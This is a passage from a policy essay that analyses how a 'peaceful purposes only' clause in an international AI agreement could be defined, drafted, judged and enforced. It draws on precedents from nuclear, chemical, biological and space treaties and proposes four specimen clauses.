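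Nuclear negotiators have dealt with the same problem. Under American law, nuclear cooperation agreements with states that lack nuclear weapons must rule out explosive devices and "any other military purpose", as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* explains. The agreement between the United States and Russia, reproduced in National Academies Press' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, also excludes military purposes but lists uses that don't count as military. These are producing radioisotopes for medical use in military hospitals, supplying a military base with power from an ordinary network, and "other similar purposes" that the two states may agree on later.

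The exemption for electricity would be riskier if applied to AI, because a base with an account at an AI company can use the model to produce a target list, while a base on the grid gets only electricity from the reactor. The hospital exemption would work better because it specifies the task.

The tests also give different results when analysts at a civilian intelligence agency use a model to translate intercepted calls and so find a missile launcher. Under the user test, this is not a breach. That test would also allow a model to choose targets for the CIA, a civilian agency that flew armed drones over Pakistan for years. It would treat close allies differently even when they do nearly the same work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon and is led by a general, while its British counterpart, GCHQ, is a civilian body under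 the foreign secretary.

The function test gives no clear answer about the launcher, because diplomats and generals both want to know where a neighbor's missiles are. Under the effect test, the translation breaches the clause if the air force bombs the launcher, but probably doesn't if the report ends up in an ambassador's briefing. When the analyst requests the translation, perhaps nobody knows which will happen.

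The readings give a third pattern of results when a company uses a model to design a missile that it hopes to sell. The user is a private firm, so the company does not breach the clause under the user test. The function is plainly military. There is no military effect yet, and there may never be one, because no army has bought the missile, although *The LLM Mirage* would count the designers' intention. Drafters could extend the user test to anybody who works for the armed forces, but that would cover the designers only once they had a contract, and it would also cover firms that do no weapons work, such as one that runs a military canteen.

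China's export rules against Japan combine all three tests. On 6 January 2026, China announced a ban on exporting any dual-use item to Japanese military users, for military end uses, or for any other use that helps enhance Japan's military capabilities, according to CM Trade Law's *China announces new export controls targeting Japan* (2026). In February, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) barred dual-use exports to 20 named entities, including a Mitsubishi shipbuilder. It put 20 more, including Subaru, on a watch list, saying it could not verify who would use the goods or for what (MOFCOM, 2026).

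Using all three tests removes the gaps between them, but the combined rule could apply to almost anything, since even a payroll system helps an army function. China can manage a rule this broad because one of its own ministries decides each case. Treaty parties would have to agree on each case or accept someone else's decision.

### The Kerch Strait order

One international tribunal has had to decide what makes an activity military. On 25 November 2018, three Ukrainian naval vessels tried to pass through the Kerch Strait into the Sea of Azov. The Russian coast guard blocked them and held them for about eight hours. When the vessels turned back, the coast guard chased them, fired on them, seized the ships, and arrested 24 servicemen. Ukraine brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both states had declared that they would not accept binding procedures for disputes about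 military activities, so the case could proceed only if the dispute was not about military activities.

In ITLOS's *Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), each side chose the label that helped its case. Russia argued that the dispute was "manifestly" military, even though it had charged the sailors with illegally crossing its border. Ukraine, whose warships had come under fire, called the incident law enforcement. The judges refused to rely solely on the type of ship or the parties' labels. They based the distinction primarily on "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities in question", taking the circumstances into account. They provisionally classed the arrest as law enforcement because the arrest followed a quarrel over rights of passage and the coast guard used force to stop ships that were leaving.

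This is close to a function test, with the user as one piece of evidence. A tribunal that followed it in an AI case would start with what the model was doing and give less weight to who owned the account. The precedent is limited because the judges were interpreting an exception to their own jurisdiction, not the words "peaceful purposes", and needed only a provisional answer. *Order of Provisional Measures in Ukraine versus Russia*, a critical article, argues that the dispute was mixed and that force against warships can hardly be mere law enforcement, given their distinct status. The arbitrators who took over the case decided in 2022 that part of the day's events had been military after all. Since experienced judges can disagree about shots fired at a warship, they could certainly disagree about whether an analyst's use of a translation tool is military.

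### One target list in two wars

Under the non-aggressive reading, nobody has to define "military", but they do have to determine whether an operation is lawful. Suppose an army uses a model to rank 200 airfields, bridges and radar stations in a neighboring country as targets. The army may use the list without breaching the clause if the neighbor has invaded and the strikes are a necessary and proportionate defense, but using it is a breach if the army is the invader. The list may be identical in both cases, so an inspector could not tell from it alone whether anyone had broken the agreement.

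Military staffs also prepare many target lists before any war begins. A secret plan is not a threat of force in the usual legal sense, so the clause would not prohibit preparing an invasion, the stage at which other states would most want to know about it.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter governs when states may use force, while humanitarian law governs how they fight. A state acting in lawful self-defense that let a model mark apartment blocks for bombing could therefore breach humanitarian law without breaching a clause that bans only what Article 2(4) bans. To cover such conduct, the clause would also have to refer to humanitarian law.

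On this reading the clause may add nothing to the UN Charter, because any use of AI that breached the clause would already be part of a breach of the ban on force in Article 2(4). The clause would not extend that ban to more states either, because the ban is also a rule of customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty.

Supporters of the clause can reply that its value would come from the rest of the agreement. The agreement could require parties to report which of their commands use frontier models for planning or targeting. A state that failed to report would be in breach, and others could show this without deciding who had started a war. The agreement could also provide its own forum and remedies, which would matter because, under the Charter, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself, and the International Court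 of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

The Kerch Strait case shows the value of a separate forum. Ukraine could not sue Russia directly for breaching Article 2(4), because Russia does not accept the court's general jurisdiction. But it could sue under the law of the sea, which both states had accepted. Ukrinform's *ITLOS orders immediate release of captured Ukrainian sailors and ships* reported that the tribunal ordered Russia to release the three vessels and all 24 sailors immediately. Russia took months to do so, freeing the sailors that September in a prisoner exchange and returning the ships in November. The order probably helped but did not work by itself.

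Diplomats could write the reporting duties without a peaceful-purposes clause. The clause would matter more for the forum, because a treaty's tribunal normally hears only disputes about that treaty. Repeating the Charter's rule in the AI agreement would let the tribunal apply it. This is the best argument for a redundant clause, but it holds only if the parties let the tribunal hear military disputes. Russia and Ukraine had both opted out of having such disputes heard under the law of the sea convention. The same opt-out in an AI agreement would keep most disputes about target lists out of the tribunal.

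### Finding a flaw to fix it or to exploit it

Cyber defense is the hardest of the nine uses to separate from its opposite, cyberattack. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could speed up both, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

Defensive and offensive security work begin in the same way. Every program relies on assumptions about what its users and other programs will send it. A security flaw is a place where an assumption can fail and let an outsider do something the programmers never intended, such as read private files. To find a flaw, defenders and attackers both have to understand the code, guess what its authors took for granted, and find a case they overlooked. Both then have to show that the failure is real. A defender uses this demonstration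 to persuade the software's maker that the problem is urgent and to check afterwards that the fix works. An attacker uses much the same demonstration as the start of a tool for breaking in. The work differs only after this point, when the defender reports the flaw and the attacker keeps it secret.

Training a model to do only the defensive half would be hard. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering and worked out ways to exploit many of them. The company attributes this skill to the model's general ability to understand and modify complex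 software, which also makes it useful to ordinary programmers.

Anthropic first gave the model to selected companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their systems before others acquired similar tools. In October 2026 it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who face fewer blocks on advanced cyber work once they qualify. The company deals with the overlap largely by checking who the user is, and a treaty that did the same would return to the user test.

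Even a purely defensive search for software flaws produces a list that an attacker would want. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching all the flaws that AI models can find. Until the flaws are patched, the same list can guide repairs or attacks. Governments already choose between these uses. In the United States, officials use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and other operations. They can reverse that decision without the model doing any further work.

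The NSA reportedly moved from defensive uses of Mythos to exploring offensive ones within months. In April, Axios could not establish what the agency was doing with the model, though other organizations were mainly using it to scan their own systems (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Curry's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that by June the agency had used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for weaknesses, and begun to explore offensive operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Curry says it is unclear whether anyone has used the model in a live operation.

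A test on the government's own networks shows how hard it is to infer purpose from technical activity alone. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the general who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the country's classified systems within hours. The Next Web (2026) cautions that this happened in an authorized exercise, not an enemy breach. The exercise was defensive because the government was looking for weak points in its own networks, but the same work against another country's networks would have been an attack.

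Under the non-military reading, a user test would forbid the NSA from scanning even its own computers. A bank could use the same model to find the same flaw in the same operating system, and the army would then benefit from the repair too. A function test might permit the scan as maintenance, but its treatment of the tests on Microsoft's systems would depend on what the agency meant to do with the results. An effect test that counted any gain in military strength would prohibit the repair, since secure networks help an army fight.

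Looking at the people and equipment involved would not separate the two purposes either. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Reid Novotny, the command's first chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations. His staff are building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any supplier. The same operators could presumably use one model for both kinds of work.

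The non-aggressive reading would permit nearly all of this. Scanning one's own systems, storing a flaw, and writing a tool to exploit it use no force against anyone. Spying through another state's computers may violate other rules, but states do not generally treat it as a use of force. The clause would matter only if somebody used the tool to cause serious harm, for instance by shutting down a power grid, and even then the attacker could claim self-defense. Every step in the NSA's reported use of Mythos, including planning an attack, could therefore comply with the clause.

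## Deciding what the clause covers and writing its words

A clause that says "for peaceful purposes only" has to specify what it covers. Older agreements cover a place, an institution or an item that one state supplies to another. An AI agreement could also cover a model, a computing facility or a use. This choice matters at least as much as how "peaceful" is interpreted, because a strict rule that covers the wrong thing leaves most military AI unrestricted.

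### What the clause attaches to

A clause that covers a place works in Antarctica because military activity there requires people and equipment on the ice. The AI equivalent would be a zone, such as a disputed border strip, in which no state may use frontier AI for military purposes. It would achieve little, because a headquarters 1,000 kilometers away could still run the model, plan an attack on the zone and radio the orders in.

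A clause about an institution restricts what its members do together, as in the European Space Agency's convention. For AI, such a clause would go into the founding treaty of an international laboratory. Each member's army could still use commercial models at home, learn from whatever the laboratory published, and hire the laboratory's staff.

Nuclear exporters attach the peaceful-purposes pledge to the things they supply. An AI supplier could do the same with chips, model weights, or access to a model on its own servers. *AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) proposed a bargain in which countries that accept controls on AI weapons would receive AI for uses such as farming and medicine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that security agreements on nuclear energy and chemistry share benefits to attract members. But the United States and China would have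 little reason to join such a bargain, because they build their own models. A company can close an account on its servers, but it can't recall weights it has released, so Meta couldn't withdraw Llama after Chinese military researchers adapted it.

If the clause names a model, or all models above a certain size, engineers can avoid it by making a different one. They can fine-tune the original, or distill it by training a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model has new weights and may fall below the size limit, yet still be good enough to rank targets. The clause would therefore have to cover derived models, and an outsider may find it hard to prove which model a derived one came from.

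A large data center is easier to find than a file, but running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any cluster of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights, so a headquarters could run such a model on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring. The cluster would serve only a few people at a time, but that is enough for a planning cell. The limit suits the proposal's purpose of stopping large training runs, but it would not suit a clause about military inference.

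A clause that covers a use, such as ranking targets, closes most of these gaps because it applies to any model in any building. But outsiders can see very little of how a model is used. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable, but think states could ban some applications if they agreed exactly which ones and could check each other's compliance. They also found that states in past wars complied better with complete bans on a weapon than with rules that allowed it in some circumstances. This counts against any clause that lets an army use a model for some tasks but not others.

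### The wording of four treaties

Rules that ban only a specific method are easy to get around. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters. The drafters of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention avoided this mistake with a general-purpose criterion, which bans items according to their purpose rather than by listing them.

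Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the National Academies reprint, parties undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Goldblat's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1997) explains "prophylactic" and "protective" from the negotiating record, but nobody settled what "other peaceful purposes" means. "Prophylactic" covers diagnosis, therapy and immunization. "Protective" covers masks, filters, detectors and decontamination equipment, but not keeping germs for defense, retaliation or deterrence.

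The word "other" implies that protection is itself a peaceful purpose. Under this treaty, an army that develops masks for its own soldiers is therefore acting peacefully, although it would not be under the non-military reading. An army that keeps anthrax to deter an attack is not acting peacefully, even if it never breaks the UN Charter. "Peaceful" here has a meaning between the two usual readings. In an AI agreement, the same wording would presumably let an army patch its networks and forbid it to store tools for a retaliatory cyberattack. But a list of unpatched flaws, unlike a gas mask, can be used for both defense and attack.

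The reference to types and quantities gives outsiders a way to test a government's explanation. A laboratory that makes small batches of vaccine, for example, doesn't need a ton of anthrax. But Goldblat points out that the parties never agreed on how much each purpose justifies, that they don't have to declare what they hold, and that nobody can verify hostile intentions as such. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. Quantity would help even less with AI, because one copy of a model is enough for any purpose and a targeting cell may use less computing power than a payroll office.

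The same article also bans equipment "designed" to use biological agents for hostile purposes. The United States took this to mean equipment whose design shows either that it could have no other use or that somebody intended it for the banned use. Goldblat thinks few items would qualify. A general-purpose model almost never would, since its makers design it for nearly everything. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is similarly limited to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. That wording works for lasers, but an AI clause should ban using a model for a task, whatever its makers designed it to do.

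The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a general-purpose criterion, but says more about what it permits. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, explains that the test of types and quantities guards against abuse of the test of intent. Article II, in the text that the OPCW, the organization that carries out the convention, publishes, then lists the permitted purposes:

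- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes"
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that are not connected with chemical weapons and don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

An army may therefore keep a poisonous rocket fuel, because it wants the fuel to burn and not to poison anyone.

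This list is a better template than the biological treaty for drafters who want to leave armies some uses of AI, since nobody has to stretch the word "peaceful" to cover them. But the list works because toxicity is only one property of a chemical, so a treaty can forbid armies to exploit it while allowing them to use the others. AI has no dangerous property that can be separated this way. An AI model uses the same abilities to rank targets as to rank suppliers, so a treaty would have to single out the dangerous tasks instead.

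The 1976 environmental modification convention, or ENMOD, restricts how states use a technology rather than the technology itself. Parties agree not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, for example to cause a tsunami. According to ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a use breaches the ban only if three conditions hold: the purpose is hostile; the use destroys, damages or injures another party; and the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" as several hundred square kilometers, "long-lasting" as months, or about a season, and "severe" as seriously disrupting or harming people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other property.

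The words "any other" suggest that all military use is hostile, but they have little effect because a use must also cause damage to breach the convention. An air force that clears fog from its own runway complies. Some governments tried to clarify or delete the damage threshold during the negotiations and again at the review conferences, but they never reached consensus, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. In *A Sleeping Giant*, Jarose reports that critics call the convention a "toothless tiger" that bans only science fiction. She argues that it also covers simple methods such as burning and poisoning when the damage passes the threshold, and the parties did agree in 1992 that military use of herbicides could breach it.

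A similar threshold in an AI clause would not cover logistics and translation, but it might cover a cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid. It would probably not cover targeting, because ENMOD applies only when the technique is "the means of destruction", and a government could say that its bombs destroyed the city and the model was used only to suggest where to drop them. Drafters could write "contributes to" instead of "the means of", but the clause would still apply only after the damage.

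The founding Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work, is worded much more strictly. Article II, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, requires the agency to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance "in such a way as to further any military purpose". "Any" leaves no room for a defensive exception, and "further" covers indirect help. But the rule applies only to assistance that the agency provides, requests, supervises or controls, so the Statute does not stop a member from building bombs with its own uranium.

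For the projects it does cover, the agency can examine a reactor's design before approving it, send inspectors at any time to see the relevant places, records and people, and take back what it supplied if the state does not correct a breach. An AI agency that lent out computing time could copy these terms, and closing an account would be much easier than shipping uranium back.

### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

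On 28 April 1956, six months before governments approved the IAEA Statute, Canada made a looser agreement to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as development aid. Under the terms summarized in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of design and manufacture, India provided the site and local labor, and the reactor was for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied the heavy water that the reactor needed to sustain its chain reaction. In return, India pledged to use the heavy water for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes".

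Neither pledge specified whether an explosion could be peaceful. According to a memo released by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, India would use Canadian fuel, and any plutonium made with it, only for peaceful purposes. The checks were also light. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel elements once a year, though Canada could ask for a joint audit.

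In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers were studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, such as digging canals. IDSA's *NPT@50* (2020) records that during the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), India claimed such explosions as part of its access to all peaceful uses. American negotiators warned of the danger and proposed to supply explosion technology or services commercially instead. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, covered both peaceful and military explosions by naming "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". India refused to sign it and remained bound only by its earlier promises.

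In November 1970 the United States told India that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that Indian officials, in a reply made public only recently, said they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Suppliers still did not insist on better wording. In a three-way 1971 safeguards agreement, published by the IAEA, India again promised to use the nuclear material in its Rajasthan power station "only for peaceful purposes".

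India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. According to the Nuclear Museum, the CIRUS reactor had produced most of the plutonium. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department telegram dated the same day, Schneider (1974) wrote that if the plutonium had come from CIRUS, the United States had a problem with the Indian government, which "of course" did not agree with the American interpretation. Schneider found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements, noting that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had mentioned a year earlier that India was studying the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives".

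Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment judged India more harshly. According to a 2006 Dawn report on his paper, he said that India had cheated and now admitted testing a weapon design. That admission undermines the claim that the explosion was peaceful even in India's own sense, but it doesn't show that the 1956 wording excluded explosives. If the device had really been for digging canals, Canada and the United States would have found no clear answer in the texts.

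The suppliers responded by changing who could buy, what inspections covered and how they worded the pledge. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India within days. Canada and the United States then became founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules (Artistes pour la paix, *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*). Both countries also threatened to withhold supplies from states that stayed outside the NPT. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the treaty within about two years.

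Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, attributes the American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 to the CIRUS affair. The act made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, so a buyer without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear material to inspection, not just the imported part. The older approach had left large gaps. According to a Canadian report in the National Security Archive, Canada's standard agreements applied safeguards to identified material such as uranium, but not to heavy water or reactors.

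Later cooperation agreements state that developing, making or detonating any nuclear explosive device is not a peaceful application of atomic energy. A buyer can no longer argue that its device is for peaceful purposes, because the rule applies regardless of why the device was built.

Drafters of an AI clause could use the same method. A government might say, perhaps truthfully, that a program that finds people inside buildings is a tool for earthquake rescue. If the clause bans "peaceful" software from becoming military, the two sides will argue about motives. If it bans using a model to choose buildings for attack, they have a narrower question to answer. That question is still harder than the nuclear one, because a choice of targets is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

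The American objection also came late. By November 1970 the reactor had been running for ten years, and India had little reason to accept a new interpretation of a deal it had already benefited from. An AI supplier who hands over weights first and explains the limits later would be in the same position. The fuel terms did rightly cover the plutonium that India produced as well as the fuel that Canada sent. The equivalent for AI is a rule that covers fine-tuned and distilled models as well as the original.

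### What draft AI treaties do instead

In three of the published draft treaties on advanced AI, the main prohibitions apply whether or not the purpose is peaceful. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have states prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, initially 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above the same figure and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same thresholds. These are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper threshold.

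The drafts apply regardless of purpose because they are meant to prevent a superintelligent system that nobody can control, which would be as dangerous in a hospital company's data center as in an army's. Such a system might also arise by accident. Scher and colleagues therefore include a presumption that any unauthorized training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors need not establish the developer's intent.

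The other reason is checking compliance. States can count and watch the chips that large-scale training needs. Scher and colleagues want monitors to distinguish training from inference on existing models, and note that controls on inference would be more invasive. A peaceful-purposes clause would need those controls, because military use of a finished model is inference.

The drafts would affect armed forces very differently. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current AI applications, so under their draft an army could keep using its existing models to rank targets. Miotti's ban covers possession and use, so it would take most of today's frontier models away from armies and everyone else. It would restrict militaries more than the non-military reading would, and civilians far more.

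The draft treaty on the book's website does consider purpose in its exceptions. An executive council could approve larger training runs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The notes to the draft also say that chip-monitoring methods should protect military secrets, which suggests that its drafters expect armed forces to keep using AI under the treaty. The draft authorizes military action, as a last resort, against projects that aim at superintelligence. It is meant to limit how capable AI becomes, so a state that also wanted to limit how armies use AI would need a separate clause.

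### Four specimen clauses

The following clauses are illustrations. Clause A is the bare phrase.

> **Clause A.** Each Party shall use frontier AI models for peaceful purposes only.

Clause B defines the phrase as non-military. A Canadian treaty on scientific cooperation, published by the Government of Canada, offers some precedent, since under it "peaceful" is to be understood "as including 'non-military'". "Including" is weak because it could mean that peaceful work covers other kinds of work as well as non-military work, so Clause B uses "excludes" instead.

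> **Clause B.** Each Party shall use frontier AI models for peaceful purposes only. "Peaceful" excludes every military use, including use in self-defense. A use is military if armed forces carry it out or request it, or if it supports the use of armed force by anyone.

Clause C bans listed purposes. Its phrase "in any circumstances" comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, and it names tasks for the same reason that the later nuclear agreements name explosive devices.

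> **Clause C.** No Party shall in any circumstances use a frontier AI model, or a model derived from one, to (a) select, rank or recommend persons, places or objects for attack; (b) guide a weapon to its target; (c) advise on the use of nuclear weapons; or (d) prepare a cyber operation to damage another State's systems. This applies whatever purpose the Party declares, and whether or not a human approves the result.

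Clause D covers a named institution and its products, in the language of the IAEA Statute.

> **Clause D.** Members shall not use the Joint Laboratory, the computing facilities listed in the Annex, or any model trained there, including copies and derived models, in such a way as to further any military purpose.

Four cases show how the clauses differ. In the first, an army depot asks a model how many truckloads of fuel and ammunition a brigade needs. In the second, a military analyst asks for a summary of a week's intercepted messages, some of which mention a missile launcher. In the third, a security team uses a model to find and repair a flaw in the army's own command network. In the fourth, a planning program uses a model to rank 200 sites in a neighboring country for bombing. The table uses the non-aggressive reading of clause A, because the main military powers would probably interpret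 an undefined phrase that way.

| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clause D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics assistant | Allowed, except in support of an unlawful attack | Breach | Allowed | Breach only if the model or computers are the laboratory's |
| Intelligence summary | Allowed in peacetime; in war, depends on whether the operation is lawful | Breach | Allowed, unless it proposes targets | Same as above |
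| Patched military network | Allowed in almost all cases | Breach | Allowed | Same as above |
| Target list | Allowed for lawful self-defense | Breach | Breach | Same as above |

Clause A would add almost nothing to the UN Charter. A government that preferred the non-military reading could announce it on signing, but a rival could respond as India did to the United States in 1970.

Clause B catches all four cases, and its simplicity is a strength if Lamberth and Scharre are right about complete bans. But it treats the depot clerk and the bombing planner alike, so a government would give up many harmless uses along with the few that frighten its neighbors. The last part of the definition covers civilian agencies. An intelligence service outside the armed forces would breach the clause if it used a model to choose targets for its own drones, because it would be supporting the use of armed force.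 It could still use a model to summarize intercepts for an ambassador. A company that used a model to design a missile before any army had asked for one would probably not breach the clause.

Clause C separates the cases roughly where most people would, but the intelligence summary is borderline. The analyst can lawfully ask the model what the messages have in common, but asking it which launcher to hit first is a breach. An army could comply by using the model only to extract each launcher's location, range and readiness, then ranking the launchers with an ordinary spreadsheet.

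Drafters could cover this divided work by extending item (a) to any output that a party uses mainly to choose targets. The extension would also cover much ordinary translation, such as the Israeli army's translation of intercepted calls. Most armed forces would probably resist it. Without it, clause C still bars the model from making the recommendation itself. That addresses the worry that officers will approve a machine's list too quickly, but does less to limit how fast an army can find targets.

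The patched network example shows another weakness in clause C. Repairing the flaw is lawful, and so is writing a program to prove it exists, even though an attacker could start from the same program. Item (d) applies only once somebody is preparing to damage another state's systems, so it depends on intention, which the rest of the clause is written to avoid.

Under clause D, whose model a depot uses matters far more than the task. The depot may plan an invasion with a commercial model on its own servers, but if it uses the laboratory's model, even the fuel estimate is a breach, because supplying a brigade furthers a military purpose. The clause is therefore easy to apply inside the laboratory but has no effect outside it. It could also cover indirect help that the members would probably not want to prohibit. Suppose the laboratory finds a flaw in a common operating system and publishes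 the repair for everyone, and an army installs it. "Further any military purpose" is broad enough to cover that, so the text should state that publishing a repair to all users is not a breach.

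## Deciding who judges, what is exempt and what follows a breach

Other articles in the same agreement can undo any of the four specimen clauses. Suppose a treaty bans all military use of frontier models, as clause B does, but another article exempts national defense. The ban would then cover almost nothing, because governments describe nearly everything their armies do as national defense. An article that let each government judge its own conduct, or withdraw overnight, would weaken the ban similarly.

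### The space station's self-judging clause

A self-judging clause lets each state decide whether its own conduct qualifies. The agreement on the International Space Station, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), combines such a clause with a promise of peaceful use. The parties are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states that act as one partner. Article 1 describes a civil station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", but the agreement's list of definitions does not include the phrase. Article 9 instead lets the partner that provides an element, such as a laboratory, decide whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful.

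This arrangement followed a quarrel over the Pentagon's plans. In December 1986 the Pentagon alarmed the other partners by saying it wanted to preserve its options for research on the station. Two months later, the United States revived the talks by promising that the station would serve only peaceful purposes, according to the Associated Press' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*. The AP's source added that Washington still wanted to keep the Pentagon's options open on the American parts. Those two positions are consistent only if "peaceful" means "non-aggressive", as the United States had long held. Under the US government's *National Space Policy*, peaceful purposes "allow for activities in pursuit of national security goals."

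The partners never agreed on what "peaceful purposes" meant. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014) describes letters that the United States exchanged with each of the other partners when they signed the first version of the agreement in September 1988. The letters confirmed that a partner could refuse to allow another partner's experiment in its laboratory if the experiment did not meet the host's interpretation of the term. The governments exchanged nearly identical letters in January 1998, when Russia joined, with Russia on the American side.

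Partners that supply resources such as electricity receive a share of the time in other partners' laboratories. If the US Air Force wanted to run an experiment in the European laboratory, Europe could apply the non-military reading and refuse. The Americans could still run it in their own laboratory under their own reading. No partner could cut off their power in protest, because Article 9 forbids partners from using their right of judgment to deny another partner the station's shared resources.

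The sentence in Article 9 therefore restricts a partner's work in its own laboratory only as much as that partner wishes, but if it wants to work in another partner's laboratory, the other partner can veto the work.

Ferrazzani and Farand, who both worked for the European Space Agency, say that the partnership made its decisions "without a trace of dispute". That may be because the clause worked, or because any partner with a contentious experiment could keep it off the station. But Petras, in *Military use of the International Space Station*, found the agreement ambiguous on whether one partner could restrict another's military use, and expected trouble once private companies began doing work of military value on board.

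States that pooled their data centers for a joint AI project could copy this rule, and each host would then decide which jobs its machines ran. A country that held to the non-military reading could keep its own computers free of military work without persuading anyone else. But the state with the most chips would judge most of the uses, including its own. Unlike a laboratory module, a model can also be copied, so one trained by a strict state could end up on a lenient state's machines. The state that contributed a model would need a veto over every copy. A host could also change its reading of the clause. After its members funded defense work in 2025, the European Space Agency could presumably apply its looser reading to the European laboratory without asking Canada or Japan.

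A self-judging clause can still allow some outside review. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel hearing Ukraine's complaint against Russia held that it could review whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted in good faith. It then ruled for Russia. An AI agreement could likewise let each government judge its own purposes but let others challenge the facts, such as whether an army had used a model its government had declared civilian.

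### A board, inspectors or a court

The IAEA divides the work of judging among inspectors, a board of governments and courts. Under its Statute, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether a breach has occurred and calls on the state to correct it. Inspectors are good at questions of fact. Under clause C, they might establish from a computer's records that a program had ranked bridges for bombing. Under clause A, they would have to decide whether the bombing was lawful self-defense, which engineers have no special competence to judge.

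A board of governments has the authority that inspectors lack, but its members vote with their allies in mind. The IAEA's Statute reserves ten board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Each board member has one vote, and the board decides most questions by simple majority. An AI agency built the same way would give the United States and China a vote on their own conduct, which might be necessary to get them to join, though neither could block a decision alone.

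The IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) lets the agency's Board demand urgent action from a state even while a dispute procedure is under way, so the state can't use the procedure to delay. The Board can also act without proof that anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It only has to find that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state can't avoid action by shutting inspectors out.

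That standard of proof would be attractive for AI because outsiders can see so little of how anyone uses a model. But if inspectors can hardly ever confirm that an army is not using a model for targeting, every party would be permanently under suspicion, and the Board's finding would mean nothing. The standard would work only for something inspectors can check, such as whether a declared data center's records are complete.

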